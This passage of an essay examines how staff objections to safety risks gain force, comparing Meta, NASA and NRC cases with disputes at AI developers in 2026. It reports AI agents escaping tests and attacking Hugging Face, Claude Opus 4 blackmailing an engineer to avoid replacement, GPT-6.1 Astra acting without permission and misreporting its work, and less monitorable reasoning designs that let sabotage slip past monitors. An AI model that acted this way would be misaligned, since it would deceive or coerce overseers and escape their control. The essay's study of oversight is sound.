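Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta's public assurances conflicted with internal research it had kept secret, according to MLex. Jurors also heard from former employees. They ordered the company to pay $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. The jury held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of that sum and Google for the rest.

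KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) cites an internal memo from the Los Angeles case stating that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. Another document stated that 1.1 per cent of teenagers used Instagram's daily time limit, according to The Indian Express' *Meta agrees to $17bn child safety settlement*. Outsiders could see that Instagram had a time limit, but not how few teenagers used it.

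These documents were better evidence of what Meta knew than of what Instagram had done to one woman. The defence pointed to abuse in her home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. Jurors had to decide only that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in those problems, not that the apps had created them. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that jurors also found that the companies knew of possible harm to minors and failed to warn users adequately. Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It has appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

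The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta will pay the $17 billion settlement reached in August over ten years if the court approves. About $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying as much between them. An independent auditor will assess whether the new safety features work. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

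Lawsuits like these give a company a reason to avoid studying the harm it may cause. If Meta had never studied its teenage users, the juries would have had less evidence. A lawyer who wants to limit future damages may advise managers to study less, or to write less down, as Purdy says 3M did. The objector would then lose both her evidence and her job of gathering it.

### Why a rare harm takes millions of people to detect

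Suppose that a serious disorder affects 1.0 in every 10,000 teenagers a year, and that a new feature on an app raises this to 1.2. A researcher wants to compare users who have the feature with similar users who don't. She accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the feature does nothing, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

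n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00012. The 5 per cent significance level gives 1.96, and the 80 per cent power gives 0.84. The study would need about 4.3 million people in each group.

She needs this many people because the number of cases varies by chance. In groups of 4.3 million, she would expect about 430 cases without the feature and 520 with it. The gap between two such counts varies by about 31 by chance alone, so a gap of nearly 90 stands out. With 10,000 people in each group, she would expect about one case in each and couldn't tell whether the feature had an effect.

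Even a rise this small would mean 2,000 extra cases a year if 100 million teenagers used the app. Meta has hundreds of millions of teenage users, so it could give the feature to some of them at random and compare the groups. An outside researcher can't assign features to anyone, and would struggle to recruit even one per cent of the people she needs. EU law now lets approved researchers request some of the platforms' data, but they still depend on the experiments a platform chooses to run.

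A large number of users isn't enough to detect a harm, because a platform doesn't usually know which of them have received a diagnosis. A national health service knows the diagnoses but not who had the feature. The best study would combine both sets of data, which needs the platform's agreement or a legal order.

A study needs far fewer people when a harm is common or the effect is large. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent takes about 3,800 people in each group, which is why surveys like Béjar's are so useful. If the disorder rose from 1 to 15 cases per 10,000, roughly the effect of smoking on lung cancer, about 6,400 in each group would be enough. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill could therefore confirm that smoking was dangerous by following about 40,000 British doctors, without help from a tobacco company.

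### What AI safety staff can see

Before a release, safety staff see almost everything known about a model's dangers, almost none of which is visible to outsiders. They have logs of incidents in training and test results, including results from versions the company never releases. They can often read the model's reasoning in full, while users usually get a summary. After release, outsiders can test the finished model themselves, but not earlier versions or the model without its safeguards.

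How long a harm takes to appear, and how hard it is to trace to its cause, depend on the kind of harm. A cyberattack may do its damage within hours, though OpenAI took days to trace the Hugging Face breach to its own agents. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would develop slowly and have many possible causes, as with harm from Instagram. A developer could study that kind of harm with the methods Meta had, and its safety staff could run into the same objections.

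AI catastrophes are different because there are no past cases to count. Statisticians at least had 23 earlier flights from which to estimate the O-ring risk, but no model has escaped human control and killed many people. Even a group of 4.3 million users wouldn't help estimate that risk.

### Estimates of extinction

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. No experiment can show which figure is closer to the truth. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a strong argument in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers, because forecasters have no similar past events or accepted theory to derive them from.

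Experience might do little to settle disagreements about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe over the next century at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first would put the chance of a safe next decade at about 99 per cent, and the second at 99.99 per cent. Ten safe years would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one estimate to the other, although they differ by a factor of 100.

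Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made a related complaint about the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. The only specific charge in the accompanying news story was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer wrote that the harms from language models so far had been "funnier than they have been terrifying", and that the larger hypotheses were untestable "for now". It acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. An outsider can't easily tell an objector who has no evidence from one who isn't allowed to share it.

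The lack of victims makes these objections weaker than most of the industrial ones. An executive deciding whether to delay a launch can estimate the lost sales, but has only a researcher's opinion to weigh against them. The researcher may also be wrong, and years could pass without anyone finding out.

But few objections inside a company rest on an estimate of extinction. A tester is more likely to claim that a model cheats on its tests, that it hides what it is doing, or that agents can escape the environment meant to contain them. Those claims can be tested, and much has changed since 2024. After the Hugging Face breach, an executive can no longer dismiss an escape during testing as science fiction. We can't infer the chance of extinction from the breach, since many more things would have to go wrong, but the people who worried about containment are now more credible on the next question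 about it.

Published safety reports also help, because they give staff evidence they can cite without revealing a secret. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it. Philip Morris, by contrast, made its scientists withdraw a paper about rats pressing a lever. Critics can object to tests like Anthropic's, as they do to animal studies, that the conditions were artificial and the result may not carry over to real use. 3M made a similar objection to the rat studies of its chemical, but the EPA thought the evidence was good enough to support a phase-out. Because a developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, a clean report is weaker evidence than an embarrassing one.

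### The dispute over less monitorable models

The 2026 argument at OpenAI over monitorability shows the weakness and the strength of objecting to a harm that nobody has yet observed. Most leading models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and a monitor, often another model, can check this text for signs of trouble. Some newer designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in long lists of numbers that it never turns into words. This may make the model faster or more capable, but it leaves the monitor less to read.

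Korbak and Balesni, two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, led a 2025 paper with about 40 co-authors from several companies and institutes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that readable reasoning was a useful but fragile safeguard, and asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing a design. When the dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, the company replied that this "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI", as Financial Express reports, and cited its own monitorability research and its safety report for Astra.

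The two sides therefore agree on the principle, but a company can support an industry-wide commitment and still adopt a less monitorable design while it waits for its rivals to sign. That may be sensible if the design brings a large advantage and rivals are about to use it. But agreement on the principle doesn't settle how much monitorability OpenAI would give up in the meantime, which was the practical question for staff who opposed the designs.

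Those staff couldn't point to anyone the change had hurt. Making a model less readable causes harm only later, if at all, when a model does something dangerous and the monitor misses it. Investigators would then find it harder to work out why, without the reasoning that might have explained the model's actions. After the Hugging Face breach, METR could use the agents' reasoning and messages to study why they had attacked. Losing monitorability is a bit like 3M getting rid of Hansen's mass spectrometers. Removing them wouldn't add PFOS to anyone's blood, but it would make the next warning much harder to support.

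There is a reasonable argument that a developer may lose less than it seems to by giving up some written reasoning, because models don't always write down what influenced them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) gave models hints to the answers of test questions and checked whether they mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, did so only about a quarter of the time. Researchers are also working on ways to read a model's internal numbers directly. Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors gave a partial answer to this argument. On tasks hard enough to need many steps, they wrote, current models have to use the written text as working memory and so can't easily keep a complicated plan out of it. A design that moves the working memory out of the text would remove that protection.

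Staff can measure by experiment how much monitorability a design loses. They can instruct a model to sabotage a task secretly and see how often the monitor catches it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor catches 90 per cent of attempts with the old design and 60 per cent with the new one. By the same formula as before, about 30 attempts with each design would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a fall from 90 to 88 per cent would take about 3,800 attempts with each. That is still practical for a developer, and worth doing because several small losses in a row could add up to the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in each, so the figures might not hold outside the tests.

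Safety staff have an advantage over Hansen because they can measure directly how often the monitor fails, while she could measure PFOS in blood but had no quick way to find out what it did to people. However, their findings are harder for outsiders to check. Other laboratories could find PFOS in blood once they had the equipment, but nobody outside OpenAI can test a design it hasn't released. Regulators and outside assessors depend on insiders to tell them that a comparison exists and what it found. This makes an insider's objection more valuable to them, and it gives a company that dislikes the result more reason to control who hears about it.

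OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how often its monitor catches the same planted sabotage under the old design and the new one. Outsiders would learn very little from those two percentages about how the new design works.

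## Staff leverage when management shares the concern

After OpenAI dismissed the researchers, it told them it agreed with them about monitorability. Objectors in the older industries seldom heard their employers agree with them. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven American tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. 3M's medical staff assured Kris Hansen that the chemical she kept finding in people's blood was doing no harm. Leaders of AI developers, however, say publicly that their technology might kill everyone. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

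An employee has leverage if managers would lose something by ignoring her. She might tell outsiders something damaging, or leave and take skills that the company needs. When managers already admit the danger, she has less to tell outsiders that would damage the company. Victor DeNoble's experiments on rats mattered because they contradicted what Philip Morris was telling smokers, but a researcher at Anthropic who announces that advanced AI could be catastrophic is repeating what her chief executive has already published. She could still reveal specifics, such as a test that the company skipped, but her confidentiality agreement probably covers those.

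Outsiders may also take her warning for advertising, a suspicion Jeffrey Wigand did not face when he warned about cigarettes. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan post that collects his remarks, also quotes him calling loss of control a legitimate worry that companies had hyped beyond the evidence. The charge of advertising is plausible when the warning comes from a chief executive who is about to sell shares, because a product that might end the world also sounds powerful. It is much less plausible when a tester reports that a model lied about its work. But the public hears general warnings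 far more often than test results, and can't tell from a general warning whether the speaker is frightened or selling something.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons on X. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, so his job was to make models more capable rather than to check them for danger. He had joined from OpenAI four months earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their equity vests, so he forfeited all of his. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

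By giving up his equity, Coxon answered the charge of marketing better than any argument could have. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned in February with a letter about a world "in peril", PC Gamer joked that "maybe his stocks just vested or something", a suspicion that could not apply to Coxon. Coxon's warning would have been much the same two months later, so credibility may be most of what he gained by giving up the equity.

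Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains, he didn't call the companies' safety work fake but thought it inadequate to the competitive pressure, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He did not describe a manager hearing and rejecting his objection to a particular decision, so he was not overruled in the way Boisjoly was.

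Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and that the difference this time was the size of the audience. Current staff also backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

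In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport says he found these replies more shocking than the resignation. He was right to pay attention to them, because someone who still works at a company has shares, colleagues and a salary to protect, and so has reasons to play the danger down. Management's own warnings probably made it easier for Hubinger and Marks to speak. In 1984 a scientist at Philip Morris could hardly have announced under his own name that the company's product might be addictive and kept his job.

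*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a surge of public attention to AI risk after the resignation, and within days Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Coxon with starting a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others do so. That may be right, but it's hard to separate Coxon's effect from that of the Hugging Face breach. According to The National, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also warned a day earlier that the world was unprepared.

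### The argument for staying at the frontier

Readers of Coxon's post naturally asked why people who believed all this would go on building the technology. Anthropic's staff mostly answer with an argument that has five premises:

1. Other companies will soon build extremely capable AI, whatever this developer does.
2. This developer is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
3. It can make AI safer only if its own models are at or near the frontier.
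4. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.
5. It will stay careful while it competes, and will stop if the danger becomes too great.

If all five are true, a careful developer should keep up with its rivals.

The claim that others will build the technology anyway is the strongest of these. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) excerpts a 30 November 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, somebody else would soon reach the same point. But even if a developer makes no difference to whether the technology is built, it can still bring it forward by a year. The claim is also about one company stopping alone, so it is no reason for several companies not to slow down together.

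It is harder to know which developer is the careful one. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", and they helped to found OpenAI that year. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI to start their own company in 2021, largely because of worries about safety. The same reasoning therefore led to two new competitors for Google. Anthropic has a record of publishing awkward results about its own models. But in the summer of 2026, about a week after OpenAI made a similar announcement, it also had to admit that some of its models had got out of their tests and into other organisations' computer systems.

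*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes a bias that affects this judgement. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned around the end of August, writes that the more charitably Anthropic's staff view their competitors, the harder they find it to justify racing them, so they have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. As evidence that OpenAI deserves more trust, he cites its decision to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which companies usually keep secret because it reveals their progress. He concedes that OpenAI might expect to benefit from a slowdown based on that measure.

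Amodei defends the need to be at the frontier with what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a leading developer's safety practices. This argument has some support. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and would have had less reason to if Anthropic had been a small company with old models. Some safety research also needs the newest models, because older ones may be unable to deceive their testers. But a company slightly behind the leader could do all of this. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

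The premise about speed is the weakest. Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by producing models whose outputs Chinese companies use to train their own. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody knows how fast the other companies would have gone without Anthropic.

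An invented example shows what one would need to know. Suppose a careful developer that stays in the race has a one in three chance of leading when it matters most, and its leadership would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 7. Staying then reduces the expected risk by one percentage point. If the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work, and so raises the risk by more than one point whoever leads, the developer would do more good by dropping out. If its rivals also copied its safety practices, staying could still reduce the risk overall even if it sped the race up somewhat more.

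The evidence on whether a developer stays careful is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but the company has withdrawn its older promise to pause alone. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this a very substantial delay in such a close race, and says that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January isn't good enough. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the delay and for moving researchers from capabilities to safety. As an employee, he had been disturbed by how strong the case had to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

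### An answer to every objection

These premises make a reasonable case for a careful developer to exist, but they cause trouble when an executive uses them to decide on a particular release.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model hides some of its actions, and she asks to delay the release by two months. An executive can accept everything she says and reply that the delay would put a less careful rival in the lead, which would be worse. She then shows that models of this kind hide far more than anyone had thought. The executive can reply that the rival's model probably does the same and that the rival won't look for it. Evidence that AI in general is dangerous makes both the release and losing the lead look worse, so the comparison hardly changes. To win the argument, the tester would have to show that her company's model is more dangerous than the rival's, but she has no access to the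 rival's model.

The executive is using an argument about whether to take part in the race to decide when to release a model. A developer that is a few months ahead or behind can usually hold back one model for some weeks and remain at the frontier, as Anthropic evidently expects to do in January. The executive should therefore have to say which rival would overtake the company, for how long, and what influence the company would lose. Sometimes the answer will be convincing, but if nobody has worked it out, the tester's objection is still unanswered.

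### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Willison later put the number of signatories at 1,324. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had 13 signatories.

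Signing the later letter was much safer. Amodei signed it, as did two of his co-founders and Pachocki. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The signatories asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, but didn't ask any company to delay a model. The letter is good evidence that staff and management agreed, but not that staff could have made management do something it didn't want to do. A demand that would have cost the companies money, such as holding a particular model until its monitoring was ready, would have been a better test of staff leverage.

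The letter was still useful to people who wanted a slowdown, because they could now see how many others did. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed another letter, urging limits on military AI. They accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The same applies to the race. After July, an executive who said rivals would never agree to slow down had to explain why so many of the rivals' staff, including some of their leaders, had asked for a way to do it.

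### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as planned. In internal tests, the model had continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, which may have been part of the problem, since a model that persists despite obstacles may also ignore limits that users have set. Jain said OpenAI was finding it difficult to balance finishing tasks with staying within those limits.

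In this case a safety finding took priority over a launch date, which is a counterexample to the claim that AI developers always ignore such findings. But several things made the decision easier. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the fault was a commercial defect as well as a danger. Customers also still had GPT-6 Astra. Only days earlier, OpenAI had paused other work on its most capable models because an agent had got around its network restrictions, so a launch would have looked reckless. There is also no report of any manager wanting to release the model anyway, so Jain's team may not have had to win an argument.

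OpenAI kept refining the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The finding therefore delayed the release by between two and a half and just under seven weeks, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that GPT-6.1 had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. Outsiders would need to know which evaluations these were before they could judge whether the new model had fixed the fault. Comparing each model only with the last one also risks the kind of drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

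Safety staff would have a harder task if they found a fault that customers liked, such as a model complying so readily with requests that it also helped criminals. They would then have to ask the company to give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers.

### November 2023

OpenAI's staff have forced the company to reverse a major decision, but they did it to bring back a chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, an arrangement meant to let it put the public interest ahead of profit. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the board left.

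The threat worked because nine in ten employees made it together and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs. If they had left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no staff. The employees also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Platformer argued that most of them preferred working for an ordinary startup, partly because that would make their equity worth millions. Others admired Altman or thought the board had acted clumsily and explained itself badly.

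OpenAI's staff got rid of directors who had the power to stop a launch and had shown that they would defy the chief executive. But this was not simply a vote against safety. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI later concluded that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the staff letter, and Jan Leike also called on the board to resign. Both had left OpenAI six months later.

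The 700 employees made a specific demand and threatened to leave if it wasn't met, while the 1,324 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" made no threat. If staff ever do use their power over a safety question, they could take either side. A long delay might lower the value of their shares, and those who believe the argument for staying at the frontier could oppose a delay in good conscience.

### Compared with a Thiokol engineer

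Boisjoly's knowledge of the booster joint was also scarce, but hardly anyone outside Thiokol needed it, whereas a pretraining researcher's knowledge is useful to every competitor.

| | Thiokol engineer in Utah, 1986 | Researcher at a frontier developer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Scarce, but mostly useful to one company | Scarce, and useful to every rival |
| Other employers | Few, and dependent on the same customer | Several, often in the same city |
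| At risk on leaving | Salary and a career in the industry | Salary and perhaps millions of dollars in unvested equity |
| Gain from a launch | A contented customer and a safer job | Often a higher share price as well |

The researcher is in the stronger position except where equity is involved. Unvested equity gives her a reason to wait, since some will nearly always vest within a few months. Vested equity gives her an interest in the company's success. If she owns $3 million in shares and a delay would lower the share price by 2 per cent, the delay would cost her $60,000. Boisjoly stood to lose little money from a delayed shuttle launch.

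A company's share price doesn't always fall when it acts cautiously. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and they rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The researcher would have become nearly half a million dollars richer on paper. One day's price can move for many reasons, but employees may overestimate what a delay would cost them.

A listing can also make it easier for employees to leave. Before it, they can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Afterwards, once any initial ban on selling has ended, they can sell whenever they like, and some will be rich enough never to need another job. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so its staff still have a reason to stay and avoid trouble. A researcher who wanted to criticise the company might sensibly wait until they had sold their shares, and several more models would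 be out by then.

Safety staff have less of this power than their colleagues. A company couldn't train its next model if its pretraining team walked out, but losing the people who test models for danger might let it release the next one sooner. A threat by safety staff to leave matters mainly when the company can't launch without their approval, or when researchers like Coxon would go with them.

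### Resigning or staying

A resignation can tell the public something, but it also takes the objector out of the next decision. The safety side lost little when Coxon resigned, because a pretraining researcher had no formal say over releases, and the resignation prompted Hubinger and Marks to say things that the public might not otherwise have heard. The trade-off was worse when Sharma resigned. Anthropic lost an experienced person who had run a team working on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and outsiders learned almost nothing. Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called his letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

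General warnings also lose their effect with repetition. Robinson admitted in his resignation essay that such departures had become "something of a cliché". Two days after Coxon resigned, a reporter at Fortune (2026) wrote, "Another day, another doomsday AI post." The public learns less from each similar resignation than from the one before, while the company still loses another person who might have objected.

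Hubinger chose to stay. He can argue about the next model with full knowledge of it, and when he says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, nobody can attribute it to a grudge. But his presence also reassures people who think a company employing him must be careful, and staying may affect his judgement. Zarkesh writes that until he left, he didn't appreciate how much his own interests had shaped his reasoning. A person who has just given up a good job has a motive to believe that leaving was right, so his new opinion isn't free of bias either.

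Whether an employee should stay or resign depends on what she knows and what she can still affect. If she will have a real say in a launch next month, she should usually stay at least until then. If managers have stopped listening and she knows something specific that she can legally disclose, she will probably do more good by leaving. An employee with only a general fear to report adds little by resigning, unless she is well known or makes a sacrifice that leads people to believe her. She may still refuse to work on a technology she thinks could kill everyone, even if her refusal changes nothing.

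Coxon suggested another course when he urged other researchers to use "this moment to call for different conditions". Employees can make such demands together without resigning, as long as managers believe they might resign. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025.

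## Arrangements that give an objection force

Coxon left open what the different conditions should be. Staff could ask their company for a right to speak, a right to a reasoned answer or a right to stop a decision, and a company can grant one without the others. A right to speak lets an employee take an objection to someone in authority without suffering for it. A right to a reasoned answer requires that person to reply to the substance of the objection, preferably in writing and before the decision takes effect. A right to stop a decision prevents the company from going ahead until the employee, or someone the employee has convinced, agrees.

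The Thiokol engineers had a right to speak, which they used for hours, but no right to a reasoned answer. Mason polled only the managers, and Boisjoly didn't see the final page of reasons until the next day. Two of those managers, Lund and Kilminster, had the right to stop the launch and could have done so by repeating what they had said earlier that evening. McDonald's refusal to sign had little force because the company could ask Kilminster to sign instead.

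### NASA's safety office and the loss of Columbia

Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The presidential commission called a chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program" and recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator and have authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986. But most safety staff still worked for the space centres, and the programmes they checked paid for much of their work. In 1990 the GAO found that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation.

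On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* lifted off, a large piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done, and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures. She found none and ended the effort without asking the engineers who were analysing the impact. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its leading edge, and the shuttle broke apart over Texas, killing its crew of seven.

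Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead that analysis, had written an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". In it he mentioned the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He showed the email to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, and later said he hadn't wanted to bypass the chain of command.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the important meetings but had not asked independent questions or given engineers a channel for dissent. It also found that engineers had had to prove the situation was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe. Lund had noticed the same reversal at Thiokol 17 years earlier. The Columbia engineers were asking only for a photograph, not for work to stop, but their managers expected them to show that they needed it before they had the evidence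 it would provide.

The Columbia accident is weaker evidence against independent safety offices than it looks, because NASA never gave its office the authority and money that the Challenger commission intended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board proposed a technical authority with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the technical requirements, and nobody could waive one without its approval. This would give an office, though not individual engineers, a real right to stop work.

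NASA's later practice came closer to a right to a reasoned answer. In June 2006 its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, declined to endorse a launch of the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, arguing that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station. The two men put their objections on the record but didn't appeal, because they accepted that the main danger was to the vehicle. *Discovery* returned safely. Unlike the top launch officials in 1986, Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he made the decision.

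### Differing Professional Opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power stations, gives its own staff a more elaborate procedure. An employee can file a Differing Professional Opinion, a formal objection to a position that the agency has already adopted. The NRC has since opened it to contractors, a group that California's SB 53 leaves out. In outline, it works like this:

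1. The employee first discusses the disagreement informally with her managers.
2. If that fails, she files a written statement of the agency's position, why she thinks it wrong, and what could happen as a result.
3. An official who runs the programme checks that the objection qualifies and sends it to the head of the office concerned.
4. The head appoints a small panel of people who weren't involved in the original decision. The employee can suggest a member.
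5. The panel agrees with her on a summary of her concerns, investigates, and makes a recommendation.
6. The head of the office decides and gives reasons in writing.
7. She can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official, whose decision ends the process.

The changes that a review panel proposed to the NRC (2002) included the appeal, the informal discussion and a 120-day limit. A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. An employee who helps prepare an inspection report can attach her disagreement to it, and the agency has to respond in writing. If the response doesn't satisfy her, she can then file a Differing Professional Opinion, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* explains.

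Michael Peck, the senior resident inspector for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power station on the Californian coast, believed that the agency was letting the plant run without proof that its equipment could survive an earthquake on newly studied faults. He objected through two formal NRC channels, filing a non-concurrence in January 2012 and a Differing Professional Opinion in July 2013. The agency rejected the opinion in 2014 and his appeal that September. Peck got a reasoned answer, and outsiders could read the dispute, but the opinion and appeal took 14 months and the reactors kept running.

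Few people use the procedure. The NRC (2014) counted 28 filings since 2004. It had decided 24 of them, and one submitter had withdrawn. The agency then had a little under 4,000 employees, so roughly one in 1,400 filed in a typical year. The NRC concluded that the process was sound and that most staff would be willing to use it. But the low number is hard to interpret, because it could mean that managers settle most disagreements early or that staff are afraid to file.

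Some evidence suggests that NRC staff fear retaliation for dissent. The NRC (1999) adopted a directive, revised in 2004, that promised to protect staff from retaliation "in any form" for expressing a differing opinion. Yet *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 2015 survey in which only 68 per cent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. About a fifth had heard of someone who met a negative reaction within the past year. Utility Dive reports that in a 2016 survey of people who had used the procedure, every response described exclusion from work and missed promotion. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, warned that all those responses could have come from one person. In 2019 the NRC was still considering how staff might report retaliation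 for raising safety concerns.

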